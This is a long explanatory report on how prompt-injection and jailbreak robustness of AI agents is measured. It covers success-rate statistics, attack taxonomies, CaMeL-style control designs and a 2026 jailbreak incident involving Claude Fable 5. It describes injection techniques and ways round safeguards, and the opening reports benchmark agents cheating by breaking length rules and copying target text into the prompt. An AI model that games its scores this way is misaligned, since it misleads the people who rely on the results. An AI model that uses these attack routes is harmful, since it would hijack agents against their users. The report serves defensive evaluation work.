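The agents can also cheat. In one *Claudini* run, after the agent ran out of real improvements, it began using longer strings than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random starting points. Its training score improved, but its attacks on new requests did not. Another agent found that it could copy the text it wanted the model to produce into the prompt.

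If the minimum test becomes a fixed requirement, developers will train their defences to pass it, which is why Nasr and colleagues warn against treating automated attacks as a target. A more useful rule would require testers to name the attacking model, its starting library and its budget, and to show that the same attacker could beat an undefended system. Human testers would still be necessary, since the 2025 search missed nine scenarios that people broke.

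### How test results age

A report that a particular attacker failed against a particular version of a product remains accurate, but it becomes weaker evidence about current attackers as attack methods improve. On GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a better algorithm raised the best success rate from 48 to 80 per cent, while the model and the computing power for each attack stayed the same. Anyone who had relied on the earlier figure would have underestimated the risk.

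A successful attack proves that a version of a product is weak, and this remains true until someone fixes it. If the attack stops working after an update, the developer may have removed the weakness, or the weakness may remain but the attack no longer fits the new version. Mao and colleagues designed their system partly to tell these cases apart. It records the condition that an attack depends on, so testers can check whether that condition still exists.

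Old attack suites also tend to become easier for new models. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest. The attacks worked 45 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16 per cent on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model may well be more robust, but the comparison favours it, because contestants had developed some of the attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro and none against Gemini 3 Pro.

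Robustness tests have no standard expiry date. The contest's organisers plan quarterly updates with new scenarios and models. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo so that testers can add newly published attacks as starting points, which should make the test stronger over time. Both approaches are based on the assumption that testers need to repeat a test when attackers improve, as well as when the product changes.

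Suppose the fictional vendor had tested its email filter in early 2026 with the best AI attacker then available, and had not changed it since. By December, an attacker could use a newer model and start from the algorithms published in *Claudini*. The *Claudini* agents did much better with a large library of earlier attacks, so each new publication may make the next automated attacker stronger.

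## What does a reported attack success rate tell you?

An attack success rate is a fraction, and testers can choose what to divide by. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports a test of AutoPI, an automated prompt-injection attacker, on 946 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. AutoPI had up to 529 attempts at each scenario and stopped after its first success. It succeeded in 42.9 per cent of the scenarios, or about 406, but made roughly 305,400 attempts in total, so its success rate per attempt was only 0.13 per cent.

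Both figures are correct, although one is more than 300 times the other. The agent had no added defence, but someone who saw only the smaller figure might have thought it was secure.

### Sample size

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, the chance of this result would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent

A true rate of 1 per cent would therefore produce a perfect score about one time in twenty. By the usual standard of 95 per cent confidence, the test rules out rates above about 1 per cent but not lower ones. In general, if none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the highest rate that the test leaves open is:

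upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n*

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Highest true rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 129 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% |

The second row applies to a real result. Anthropic released its Claude Opus 5 model in July 2026 with a system card, the safety report a developer publishes alongside a model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the model's browser agent succeeded in none of the card's 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations the agent will face, the same attacker could still succeed in up to 2.3 per cent of those situations.

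The test scenarios probably weren't a random sample, because testers usually write them or select them for a purpose. The calculation allows for bad luck in drawing the sample, but not for a sample that leaves out the situations that matter.

Repeating an attack adds no information if the filter always gives the same verdict on the same text, so sending one email 300 times amounts to a single trial. Sending 300 minor rewordings of that email provides more information, but still less than 300 unrelated attacks would.

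### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

At the 0.05 per cent rate reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, the chance of at least one successful attack is 4.9 per cent over 100 attempts, 39 per cent over 1,000 and 99 per cent over 10,000.

The formula can be badly wrong when some scenarios are easier to break than others. Suppose 1 per cent of scenarios break on every attempt and the other 99 per cent never break. The success rate for a single attempt is 1 per cent, so the formula gives 63 per cent for 100 attempts. The true rate is still 1 per cent, because the extra attempts only break the same scenarios again.

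ASR@k, which counts broken scenarios instead of successful attempts, avoids this problem if testers measure it directly. If *p*ᵢ is the chance of success per attempt in scenario *i*, and attempts within a scenario are independent, then:

ASR@k = average over all scenarios of 1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*

This is never higher than what the simpler formula gives for the average *p*, and it is lower whenever scenarios differ in *p* and *k* is more than 1. Attacks on the easy scenarios succeed early, so further attempts at them don't raise the success rate.

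Attackers who learn from their failures can cause the opposite error. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, no attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded until after the first round. Anyone who put that first-round rate of zero into the formula would have predicted no successes, however long the contests lasted.

### The US agent-hijacking tests of January 2025

In January 2025, the US government published a test that shows the effect of using new attacks and of repeating attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested an agent powered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet for "agent hijacking", their term for indirect prompt injection. They used AgentDojo, after fixing bugs in its scenarios and adding new attacker goals, such as running malicious code on the user's computer.

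The strongest of AgentDojo's existing attacks succeeded against the model 11 per cent of the time. CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this particular model. The red team built its attacks using a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time.

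Because the final test used different user tasks, the red team can't have achieved this result just by tailoring attacks to the tasks in the test. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and messaging environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the agent's environment.

For its experiment on repeated attempts, CAISI chose five attacker goals. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The others were to run a malicious script, forward a two-factor authentication code, send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day, and steal and delete files before demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent after one attempt and 80 per cent after 25.

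If each attempt had independently had a 43 per cent chance of failing, practically every attack would have succeeded at least once in 25 attempts, since 0.43²⁵ is less than one in a billion. In fact, about a fifth of the attacks failed all 25 times. Reporting only the single-attempt rate would therefore have understated the risk from repeated attempts, but extrapolating from that rate would have overstated it.

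The averages also don't show which goals the attacker achieved. The malicious script, which could let an attacker launch further attacks, often succeeded. Large-scale data theft succeeded less often, and the average gives it the same weight as the harmless email even though it would do far more harm. CAISI therefore recommends reporting results for each goal as well as the overall rate.

### How AI companies report attempts

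Anthropic has published some results for different numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time on one attempt, 33.6 per cent within ten and 63 per cent within 100.

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 also separates results by type of agent and by safeguards. According to VentureBeat, a single attempt to attack an agent that operated a computer through its graphical interface succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time without added safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6 per cent without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. Someone could truthfully quote any of these figures as the model's attack success rate.

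The table compares the reported rates with those that the simple formula gives:

| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five attacker goals | 57% | 25 | Over 99.9% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

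The formula's prediction is fairly accurate for ten attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 but much too high for 100, so extrapolating from a few attempts to many is risky. The reported rates may level off because some scenarios resist attack, or because the agent isn't capable of doing what the attacker wants. Damianakis and Psounis checked for the second possibility by giving the agent each attacker's task 50 times as an ordinary user request. If the agent never completed the task, a failed attack on that scenario is little evidence of the agent's security.

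The Decoder reports that the attack success rate after 15 attempts in a Gray Swan test was 2.0 per cent for Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The two rates are comparable because both models were given the same test and the same number of attempts. Comparing Opus 5's rate with Opus 4.5's 63 per cent after 100 attempts would exaggerate the improvement, and the attacks may also have differed.

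Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon also gives the number of attempts behind some of its results. According to Damianakis and Psounis, an adaptive attacker with 150 attempts per scenario failed to break Gemini 3.8 Flash in 60 per cent of scenarios, an ASR@150 of 40 per cent.

OpenAI has been less consistent. VentureBeat describes the attack success rates in OpenAI's older system card for o1 as single-attempt figures. The 0.05 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol is also a rate per attempt. However, OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers by scenario and did not give the number of attempts.

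Even when two companies report the same number of attempts, the attackers may have had very different computing resources. Including training, one attempt by AutoPI took about 0.6 seconds of graphics processor time, while one by PIMiner, an attacker that uses a library of strategies collected in advance, took about 14.5 seconds. AutoPI could therefore make more than 20 attempts in the processor time PIMiner needed for one.

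Knowing that attackers "broke" a model tells you very little if they made enough attempts. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. Each model faced roughly 20,000 attempts on average. If each attempt independently had a 0.05 per cent chance of success, a model facing that many would almost certainly fail at least once. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, which is more useful to someone choosing between them.

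Anthropic and Google also replay a fixed set of attacks from that contest, according to Damianakis and Psounis. CAISI found that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A low success rate on the replayed attacks is therefore less impressive if contestants developed them against a less robust model.

### More attacks, but not a stronger defence

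A test can have a large sample and allow many attempts but still use only a few kinds of attack. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for this problem in attacks that developers use for adversarial training. It ran two automated attackers, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on the small model Qwen3-4B. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and broke 69 per cent of the 560 training tasks at least once. RL-Hammer found 4,282 and broke 33 per cent.

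The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each set of attacks. They tested both copies on 40 tasks from another benchmark, using three attacks that neither copy had seen in training, and recorded the highest success rate of the three. The copy trained on PISmith's larger set was hijacked in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's set in 11.

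A difference of eight tasks is not conclusive. Treating the two results as independent random samples gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference of about −1 to 41 percentage points. The researchers repeated the comparison with another model and another training method. PISmith's attacks again produced the weaker defence in two of the other three comparisons, but only by one or two tasks. In the third, they produced the stronger defence by one task. The experiment is good evidence that a larger set of attacks does not guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training.

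He et al. suspected that two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, kept reusing a few strategies. They had a language model identify the strategies in each attacker's set of attacks, then rate from 0 to 1 how well those strategies explained a type of attack that neither set contained. RL-Hammer's score stopped rising at about 0.20 with Qwen3-4B. PISmith's score stopped improving after the early rounds, so the additional attacks it found added little that was new.

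PIPETTE's own attacker gets an extra reward when a successful attack uses a strategy it hasn't already found. Its score reached about 0.60, and the model trained on its attacks with the same method was hijacked in 8 of the 40 tasks. But the attacker also collected the most attacks, 8,299, so variety may not explain all of the improvement. He et al. do not claim that poor coverage was the only cause, and they did not check the language model's ratings against human judgements.

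With the complete PIPETTE defence on Llama-3.1-8B, one adaptive attack succeeded in none of the 40 tasks, but the true success rate could still be as high as 7.2 per cent. The same attack had succeeded in only three tasks against the undefended model, so there was little room for the defence to show an improvement. Results from another attack are much better evidence that the defence works, because that attack succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B in 92.5 per cent of tasks without the defence and 10 per cent with it.

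### Measuring coverage with PIAtlas

To measure coverage, testers have to decide what counts as a different technique. Damianakis and Psounis use PIAtlas, a classification they introduced in *SoK*, a review of prompt injection. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a common label for such reviews, and the jailbreak review mentioned earlier is a separate paper.) PIAtlas has six classes, according to which part of an injection the attacker changes to influence the model:

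- the instruction itself, such as by replacing the user's request;
- its apparent source, such as by imitating a system message;
- how easy it is to read, such as by encoding it or switching languages;
- the reason to comply, such as by claiming authority or urgency;
- the situation, such as by presenting the request as fiction or a game;
- the form of the response, such as by discouraging a refusal.

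AutoPI's version divides these classes into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. The classification does not depend on what the attacker wants or how the text reaches the agent, so an email and a web page that use the same trick count as one technique, even if the first is meant to steal a file and the second to trigger a payment.

AutoPI starts with a standard attack if the testers have one, then writes an injection for every sub-technique. If an injection fails, a second language model explains why, and AutoPI tries up to three new versions. Its coverage is the share of classes, techniques or sub-techniques for which at least one injection succeeded.

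Damianakis and Psounis compared this sweep with other attackers on Qwen3.6-35B. These included AutoPI with a different strategy, which only rewrote the standard attack, and Climbing the Hill, an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. In the table below, each attacker had as many attempts as the researchers could run, so the attackers did not use equal resources.

| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked, out of 34 |
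|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the standard attack | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 100 | 65.4% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 100 | 87.4% | 21 |

Climbing the Hill succeeded in about twice as many scenarios as AutoPI's sweep, but more than 99 per cent of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. A developer who blocked that technique might greatly reduce Climbing the Hill's success rate and still leave many other techniques working. The sweep would be better at finding those other techniques, but its lower success rate would make the agent look safer.

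A high coverage figure reflects well on the test if it counts the techniques the testers tried, but badly on the defence if it counts the techniques that worked. If a report gives only the number that worked, and that number is two, the defence may have stopped 32 others or the testers may have tried only those two. The report therefore needs to give both the number tried and the number that worked.

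An attack success rate can depend heavily on how well the attacker's search covers the available techniques. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's general adaptive attacker succeeded in 40 per cent of scenarios, while an attacker restricted to one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation, succeeded in 64 per cent. The general attacker could presumably have used that technique too, but its search did not exploit it fully.

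Defences can also rank differently when an evaluation counts the distinct vulnerabilities it finds instead of measuring the attack success rate. Damianakis and Psounis describe tests with another attack tool, ASPIRE, which treats each distinct combination of harm, attack method and environment as one vulnerability. The PIGuard classifier lowered the attack success rate more than MELON or spotlighting did, but it removed only 12.5 per cent of the distinct vulnerabilities, while MELON removed 18.8 per cent. None of the three reduced the number of attack methods that worked at least once.

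AutoPI's advantage in coverage comes partly from how Damianakis and Psounis measured it, because they used PIAtlas both to write the attacks and to count the techniques. They tried to limit this by having a language model label the successful attacks with the attacker's identity hidden. In equal samples of 98 successful attacks, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 techniques against 20.4. On two measures of how much the texts differed that did not depend on PIAtlas, PIMiner matched AutoPI on one and beat it on the other across all scenarios.

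A technique that never worked in an evaluation may still be dangerous. Fifty-four of the 132 sub-techniques do not appear in any of the sweep's successful attacks, but AutoPI stopped after its first success in each scenario, so it may never have tried some of those 54. Three broader techniques, including emotional appeals, failed for AutoPI but worked for at least one of the other attackers.

### Why no list of techniques can be shown to be complete

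Nobody can test every possible injection. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰ possible 50-token texts. Damianakis and Psounis expect the texts that work to cluster around a limited number of techniques, which would make a systematic search possible. But they call this a conjecture and describe the coverage of their six classes as "a falsifiable hypothesis, not a closed guarantee".

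A single attack that fits none of the classes would show that the list is incomplete, but such an attack may exist even if researchers look for one and don't find it. Training and new features may also give future models weaknesses that current ones don't have, so a list that is complete today could become incomplete even if attackers' knowledge doesn't change.

Adding a category called "other" would make a list of attacks complete by definition. A test could then include one attack from every category, but the result for the attack from "other" would be almost no evidence about the rest of that category. A broad category such as "claims of authority" has a similar problem, because it covers an unlimited number of possible emails, and a defence may stop one and miss another.

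*SoK* maps thousands of attacks from 20 public datasets to PIAtlas and finds that they usually combine several techniques. But AutoPI tried only one sub-technique at a time. Its 132 sub-techniques could form 8,646 pairs and 374,660 groups of three, and each combination could be worded in many ways.

The number of techniques in the classification will also grow as researchers discover more. If a test covers 31 of 34 techniques and researchers then add six new ones, its coverage falls from 91 to 78 per cent, although neither the test nor the product has changed. Anyone reporting a coverage figure therefore needs to state which classification the testers used, and which version of it.

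PIAtlas is still useful for finding obvious omissions, such as a benchmark with no attacks in other languages, because a tester does not need a complete list to notice them. According to Damianakis and Psounis, common agent benchmarks use only two to four of the six classes. *SoK* also finds that attackers in the email contest run by Abdelnabi and colleagues favoured kinds of attack that curated benchmarks under-represent.

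### The vendor's 2 in 1,000

The fictional vendor's email filter missed 2 of 1,000 known injections, a rate of 0.2 per cent. If the 1,000 injections were independent random samples of the attacks customers will face, the true rate could be as high as 0.63 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

But the 1,000 emails consisted of 50 techniques, each written for 20 goals, so they were not independent. If both misses involved the same technique, 1 of the 50 techniques worked at least once. Treating the techniques as a random sample gives an upper limit of 9.1 per cent for the share of techniques that can get past the filter. If the misses involved two techniques, the limit is 12.1 per cent. Neither limit accounts for the vendor's choice of techniques that were already known.

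The same results give a higher success rate when counted by goal, as an attacker might count them. The vendor made 50 attempts at each of 20 goals, one with each technique. If the two emails that the filter missed had the same goal, the attacker achieved 1 goal in 20, an ASR@50 of 5 per cent. If they had different goals, the rate was 10 per cent. Both figures assume that the agent obeyed the missed emails, but the vendor has not said whether it did.

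A new attacker who sends 1,000 different emails, each with an independent 0.2 per cent chance of getting through, has an 86 per cent chance of at least one success. If the filter always gives the same result for the same text, resending a blocked email won't work. But an attacker who has found one of the two emails that get through can send it to every customer who uses that version of the filter.

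You also can't tell from the figure how the 50 techniques were distributed across PIAtlas's six classes. Suppose 980 of the emails came from four of the classes and 20 from a fifth, and both misses were in the fifth. The filter would have stopped every attack in the first four classes but missed 10 per cent of those in the fifth, and the vendor would have no evidence about the sixth.

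## Can a defence be shown secure without testing it against attacks?

Some researchers think testing is the wrong way to establish security, because a test covers only some possible attacks. A mathematical proof, or a design that makes certain actions impossible, can cover every attack of a given kind, including those nobody has invented yet.

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, supports this view in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). He considers a detector that catches 99 per cent of injections a failure by the standards of application security, because attackers will look for the other 1 per cent. Developers fixed the comparable flaw in databases mainly by sending commands and data separately, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious text. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands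 argue that each new detector only prompts attackers to find a new way around it. Some of the most successful attackers also favour secure design. Five of the researchers who broke the twelve defences with Nasr had earlier helped to design CaMeL, which restricts what a hijacked agent can do.

### Randomised smoothing

Certified robustness is a proof that changing an input by up to a stated amount cannot alter a model's output. Randomised smoothing provides such proofs for image classifiers. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) describes a version that makes many copies of an image and adds different random noise to each. An ordinary classifier labels all the copies, and the most common label becomes the answer.

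If an attacker alters the original image slightly, noisy copies of the altered image will look much like noisy copies of the original, because the noise is far larger than the alteration. The vote can shift only a little, so a label with a large majority will still win.

The size of the change that the vote can withstand depends on three numbers. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p*_A a lower limit on the winning label's share of the vote, and *p*_B an upper limit on any other label's share. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The answer can't change if the total change to the image, measured by L2, is less than:

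*R* = (σ ÷ 2) × [Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B)]

*R* is about 0.64 when σ is 0.5, the winning label has at least 90 per cent of the vote and no other label has more than 10 per cent. Within that limit, an attacker could change one pixel by 163 on a scale of 0 to 255, or 100 pixels by 16 each. The proof covers every change within the limit, however much computing power the attacker has. The random-resizing defence that Athalye and colleagues broke also relied on randomness, but it had no proof.

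The proof holds for any original classifier, but only if the operator uses the noisy vote in the real product. Testers also have to estimate the vote shares from a limited number of copies, so there is a small chance, set in advance, that a certificate is wrong.

A certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that mistakes a cat for a dog may provably keep making that mistake. Cohen and colleagues therefore counted only images that the classifier labelled correctly and for which the proof ruled out any change of label. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs:

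| Size of change covered (L2) | Images certified and correct | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Resisting larger changes takes more noise, which makes the images harder to recognise. Researchers later improved on these results by adding adversarial training, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022).

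Warping or recolouring a picture can change many pixels at once and far exceed the certified size, even if a person would hardly notice. A better calculation would not extend the guarantee that far, because Cohen and colleagues prove that for any change larger than *R*, some classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer.

Like Dai and colleagues' theory, the method is hard to apply to email. A proof that small edits don't affect a filter would offer little protection against an attacker who writes a completely new message.

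### How CaMeL controls an agent

CaMeL takes a different approach. Its designers accept that an attacker may fool a model, and they limit what the agent can do as a result. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published it in 2025, building on a two-model design that Willison had proposed in 2023. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain the process in *CaMeLoT*:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside material, and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
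2. When the plan needs information from an email, file or web page, a quarantined model reads the material and extracts it. This model can't use any tools.
3. An interpreter, the program that carries out the plan, tags each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Data derived from other data inherits the tags.
4. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter applies a policy, which allows or blocks the action according to the data involved and its tags.

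Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues define the resulting guarantee in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). The agent can use tools only in ways the plan sets out, and the plan depends only on trusted information. Untrusted text can influence which branch of the plan the agent follows, but can't add a new branch. Every tool use must also comply with the operator's policies.

This guarantee holds only if the user's request is trustworthy, the operator has correctly identified which tools return untrusted data, the policies forbid what the operator wants to prevent, and the interpreter tracks data without errors. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) question whether the user's request can be trusted, because a phishing message could persuade a user to give the agent a request that an attacker wrote.

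In an example from the CaMeL paper that Willison discusses, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The meeting notes contain the document's name and Bob's email address. The privileged model writes a plan to find the notes, extract both details, fetch the document and send it.

Suppose an attacker has added an instruction to the notes telling the agent to forward the user's whole inbox. The instruction may influence the quarantined model's output, but that model has no tools and the plan has no step for forwarding an inbox, so the attack fails however the attacker words it.

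A better attack would make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The plan would stay the same, but the document would go to the attacker. Separating the two models doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL relies on the tags. The interpreter has recorded that the address came from the notes, and the policy allows emails only to trusted recipients, so CaMeL blocks the email or asks the user to approve it.

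The agent will also ask the user when Bob's real address isn't on the trusted list, and people who see too many such questions start approving them without reading them.

### Harm within the permitted actions

Now suppose the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but an attacker has replaced the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. The plan already includes a payment, and the user wants its details to come from the file, so the attacker doesn't need to add an action or divert the agent from its task.

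Garby and colleagues saw this happen with Randori, an agent they built on principles similar to CaMeL's. The attacker succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs, both times with a version of this attack. Randori can make explicit exceptions to its rules on untrusted data, and it needed one to pay a bill from a file. Without exceptions, the attack failed, but the agent couldn't pay genuine bills from files either. A rule based on where data came from can't distinguish a real bill from a forgery in the same file. CaMeL's designers had seen the same attack in their own tests and considered it outside their threat model.

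A plan can also permit too much. In one task in the banking tests, the agent had to read a file and follow the instructions in it. With CaMeL's policies switched off, the privileged model sometimes wrote a plan that let the file's contents determine which of the available tools to use. Two attacks succeeded this way, even though the agent never departed from its plan.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking have a similar problem. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that such an agent needs a plan with about 40 branches on average, compared with about four for AgentDojo's tasks, because it must prepare for whatever might appear. Many plans include a step for closing cookie notices. The researchers disguised an advert as a cookie notice, and the agent clicked on it and went to a site the attacker chose. Policies help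 little because a click can do anything from closing a window to deleting a file. Comparing the screen with the web page's code stopped only some versions of the attack.

An agent can cause harm without using a forbidden tool. Tallam and Miller point out that it may copy an attacker's instruction into a summary, and the user may then follow it. Policies also apply to one action at a time, which makes it hard to express rules about a whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every incident ticket it opens. Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to check rules like this before the plan runs.

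### When an assumption is false

Even if every agent in a system has CaMeL's guarantee, the system as a whole may not. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL-protected agents. One searched a database, one sent notifications, and one coordinated the other two. The user asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an attacker's instruction.

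The database agent and the coordinator kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its message to the notification agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request. The notification agent's privileged model therefore read the attacker's instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

In a larger test with five models, static attacks on systems of this kind succeeded only 0.2 per cent of the time, despite the flaw. The researchers fixed the flaw by making agents send untrusted data separately from instructions, and none of the attacks then succeeded. Their explanation of why the fix works is better evidence for it than the fall from 0.2 per cent to zero.

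Garby and colleagues found flaws in CaMeL's interpreter. It tagged a variable as secret when secret information caused the variable to change, but not when secret information caused it to stay the same. A plan could therefore reveal whether a bank balance was above a certain amount by leaving a variable unchanged. The interpreter also treated untrusted text as trusted once a plan inserted it into a longer text. With its policies on, CaMeL had blocked the attack in every banking test that ran to completion, so the test results did not reveal these flaws.

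To rule out such errors, Garby and colleagues wrote an interpreter with a computer-checked proof. The proof shows that, whatever program the agent writes, secret data can affect public output only through whether the program finishes. But developers must still label their data sources correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool. A plan can also make exceptions for untrusted data, as Randori's did for the fraudulent payment.

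### The cost in finished tasks

Tallam and Miller say the first version of the CaMeL paper reported that the agent completed 67 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks. Later tests have often found a lower rate. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's software for this test, which may have affected the result. When Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with AutoDojo, CaMeL was the most effective overall but also caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of the five models.

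Much of the drop in task completion comes from the policies. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, three times each. With GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 32 of 48 runs with policies off and 18 of 48 with them on. With another model, MiMo-v2.5, successes fell from 34 to 18. The sample is small, but a similar system called TypeGuard showed the same pattern, completing 15 of 21 messaging tasks without policies and 8 with them.

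Separating the two models itself lowers task completion, because the privileged model must write its plan without seeing the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this with policies off, on 112 professional tasks that a coordinating agent delegated to others. Giving each agent CaMeL's protection lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models may therefore reduce the drop caused by planning without seeing the data, but they are less likely to reduce the drop caused by a policy that forbids something the task requires.

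Performance fell more for agents that operate a computer. Foerster and colleagues tried their version of CaMeL on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without it. The protected agent completed 31 on its first attempt and 62 within five. The paper's claim that the agent keeps up to 57 per cent of its performance is based on the five-attempt result, but a real user might not be able to tell which attempt had succeeded, or to undo the others.

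Training an agent to resist attacks doesn't guarantee security, but it usually reduces task completion less than defences that do. The agents that He and colleagues trained with PIPETTE completed nearly as many tasks as undefended ones.

### From a list of attacks to a list of assumptions

The security of a system like CaMeL depends on whether its assumptions are true, not on how closely known attacks resemble future ones. This is usually better for a buyer, because a short list of assumptions is easier to inspect than an unlimited set of possible emails. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, highlights a paper by 11 researchers whose designs make a similar trade, preventing agents from performing arbitrary tasks in return for better protection.

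Suppose the fictional vendor replaces its email filter with a design like CaMeL's and promises that no incoming email can add an action to the agent's plan. Even a valid proof of this applies only to a description of the system, and the product may differ from that description. The vendor may have switched off the security policies so that the agent completes more tasks, or listed the company's shared drive as a trusted source although outsiders can upload files to it. The agent may also pass its summaries to a second agent that treats them as instructions.

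A buyer can look for these problems in the product's settings and data connections, and testers can check what the buyer finds. For example, testers could put a harmless marker phrase in an email and see whether it reaches the privileged model. If it does, the guarantee doesn't apply to that product, even if every known attack has failed. Ma and colleagues say that CaMeL's resistance to reworded attacks depends on correct policies, so a tester may learn more by examining one policy than by rewording the same injection many times.

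## What did the suspension of Claude Fable 5 show about choosing what to test?

Testers can't say whether a system is secure until somebody has decided which failures matter. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about which failures mattered for Claude Fable 5, a public version of the company's best model for finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic had tested mainly for jailbreaks that would unlock a wide range of those abilities. The government acted on a much narrower jailbreak, and everyone lost access to the model for almost three weeks.

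### From release to suspension

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passed certain risky requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card reported that Fable 5 therefore performed much like Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks, while Mythos 5 scored far higher.

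Before the release, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). But *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, cites the model's documentation as evidence that the UK institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours. Within days, the institute had extended it to long tasks that the model carries out as an agent. Both accounts can be true if that jailbreak worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal.

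Soon after the launch, a hacker publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 with a prompt. Anthropic said it wasn't a real jailbreak, as SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports. Such disputes are hard for outsiders to settle, because a model's output can look forbidden without containing anything the safeguards were meant to stop.

The US government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers whose prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. CNAS says researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model.

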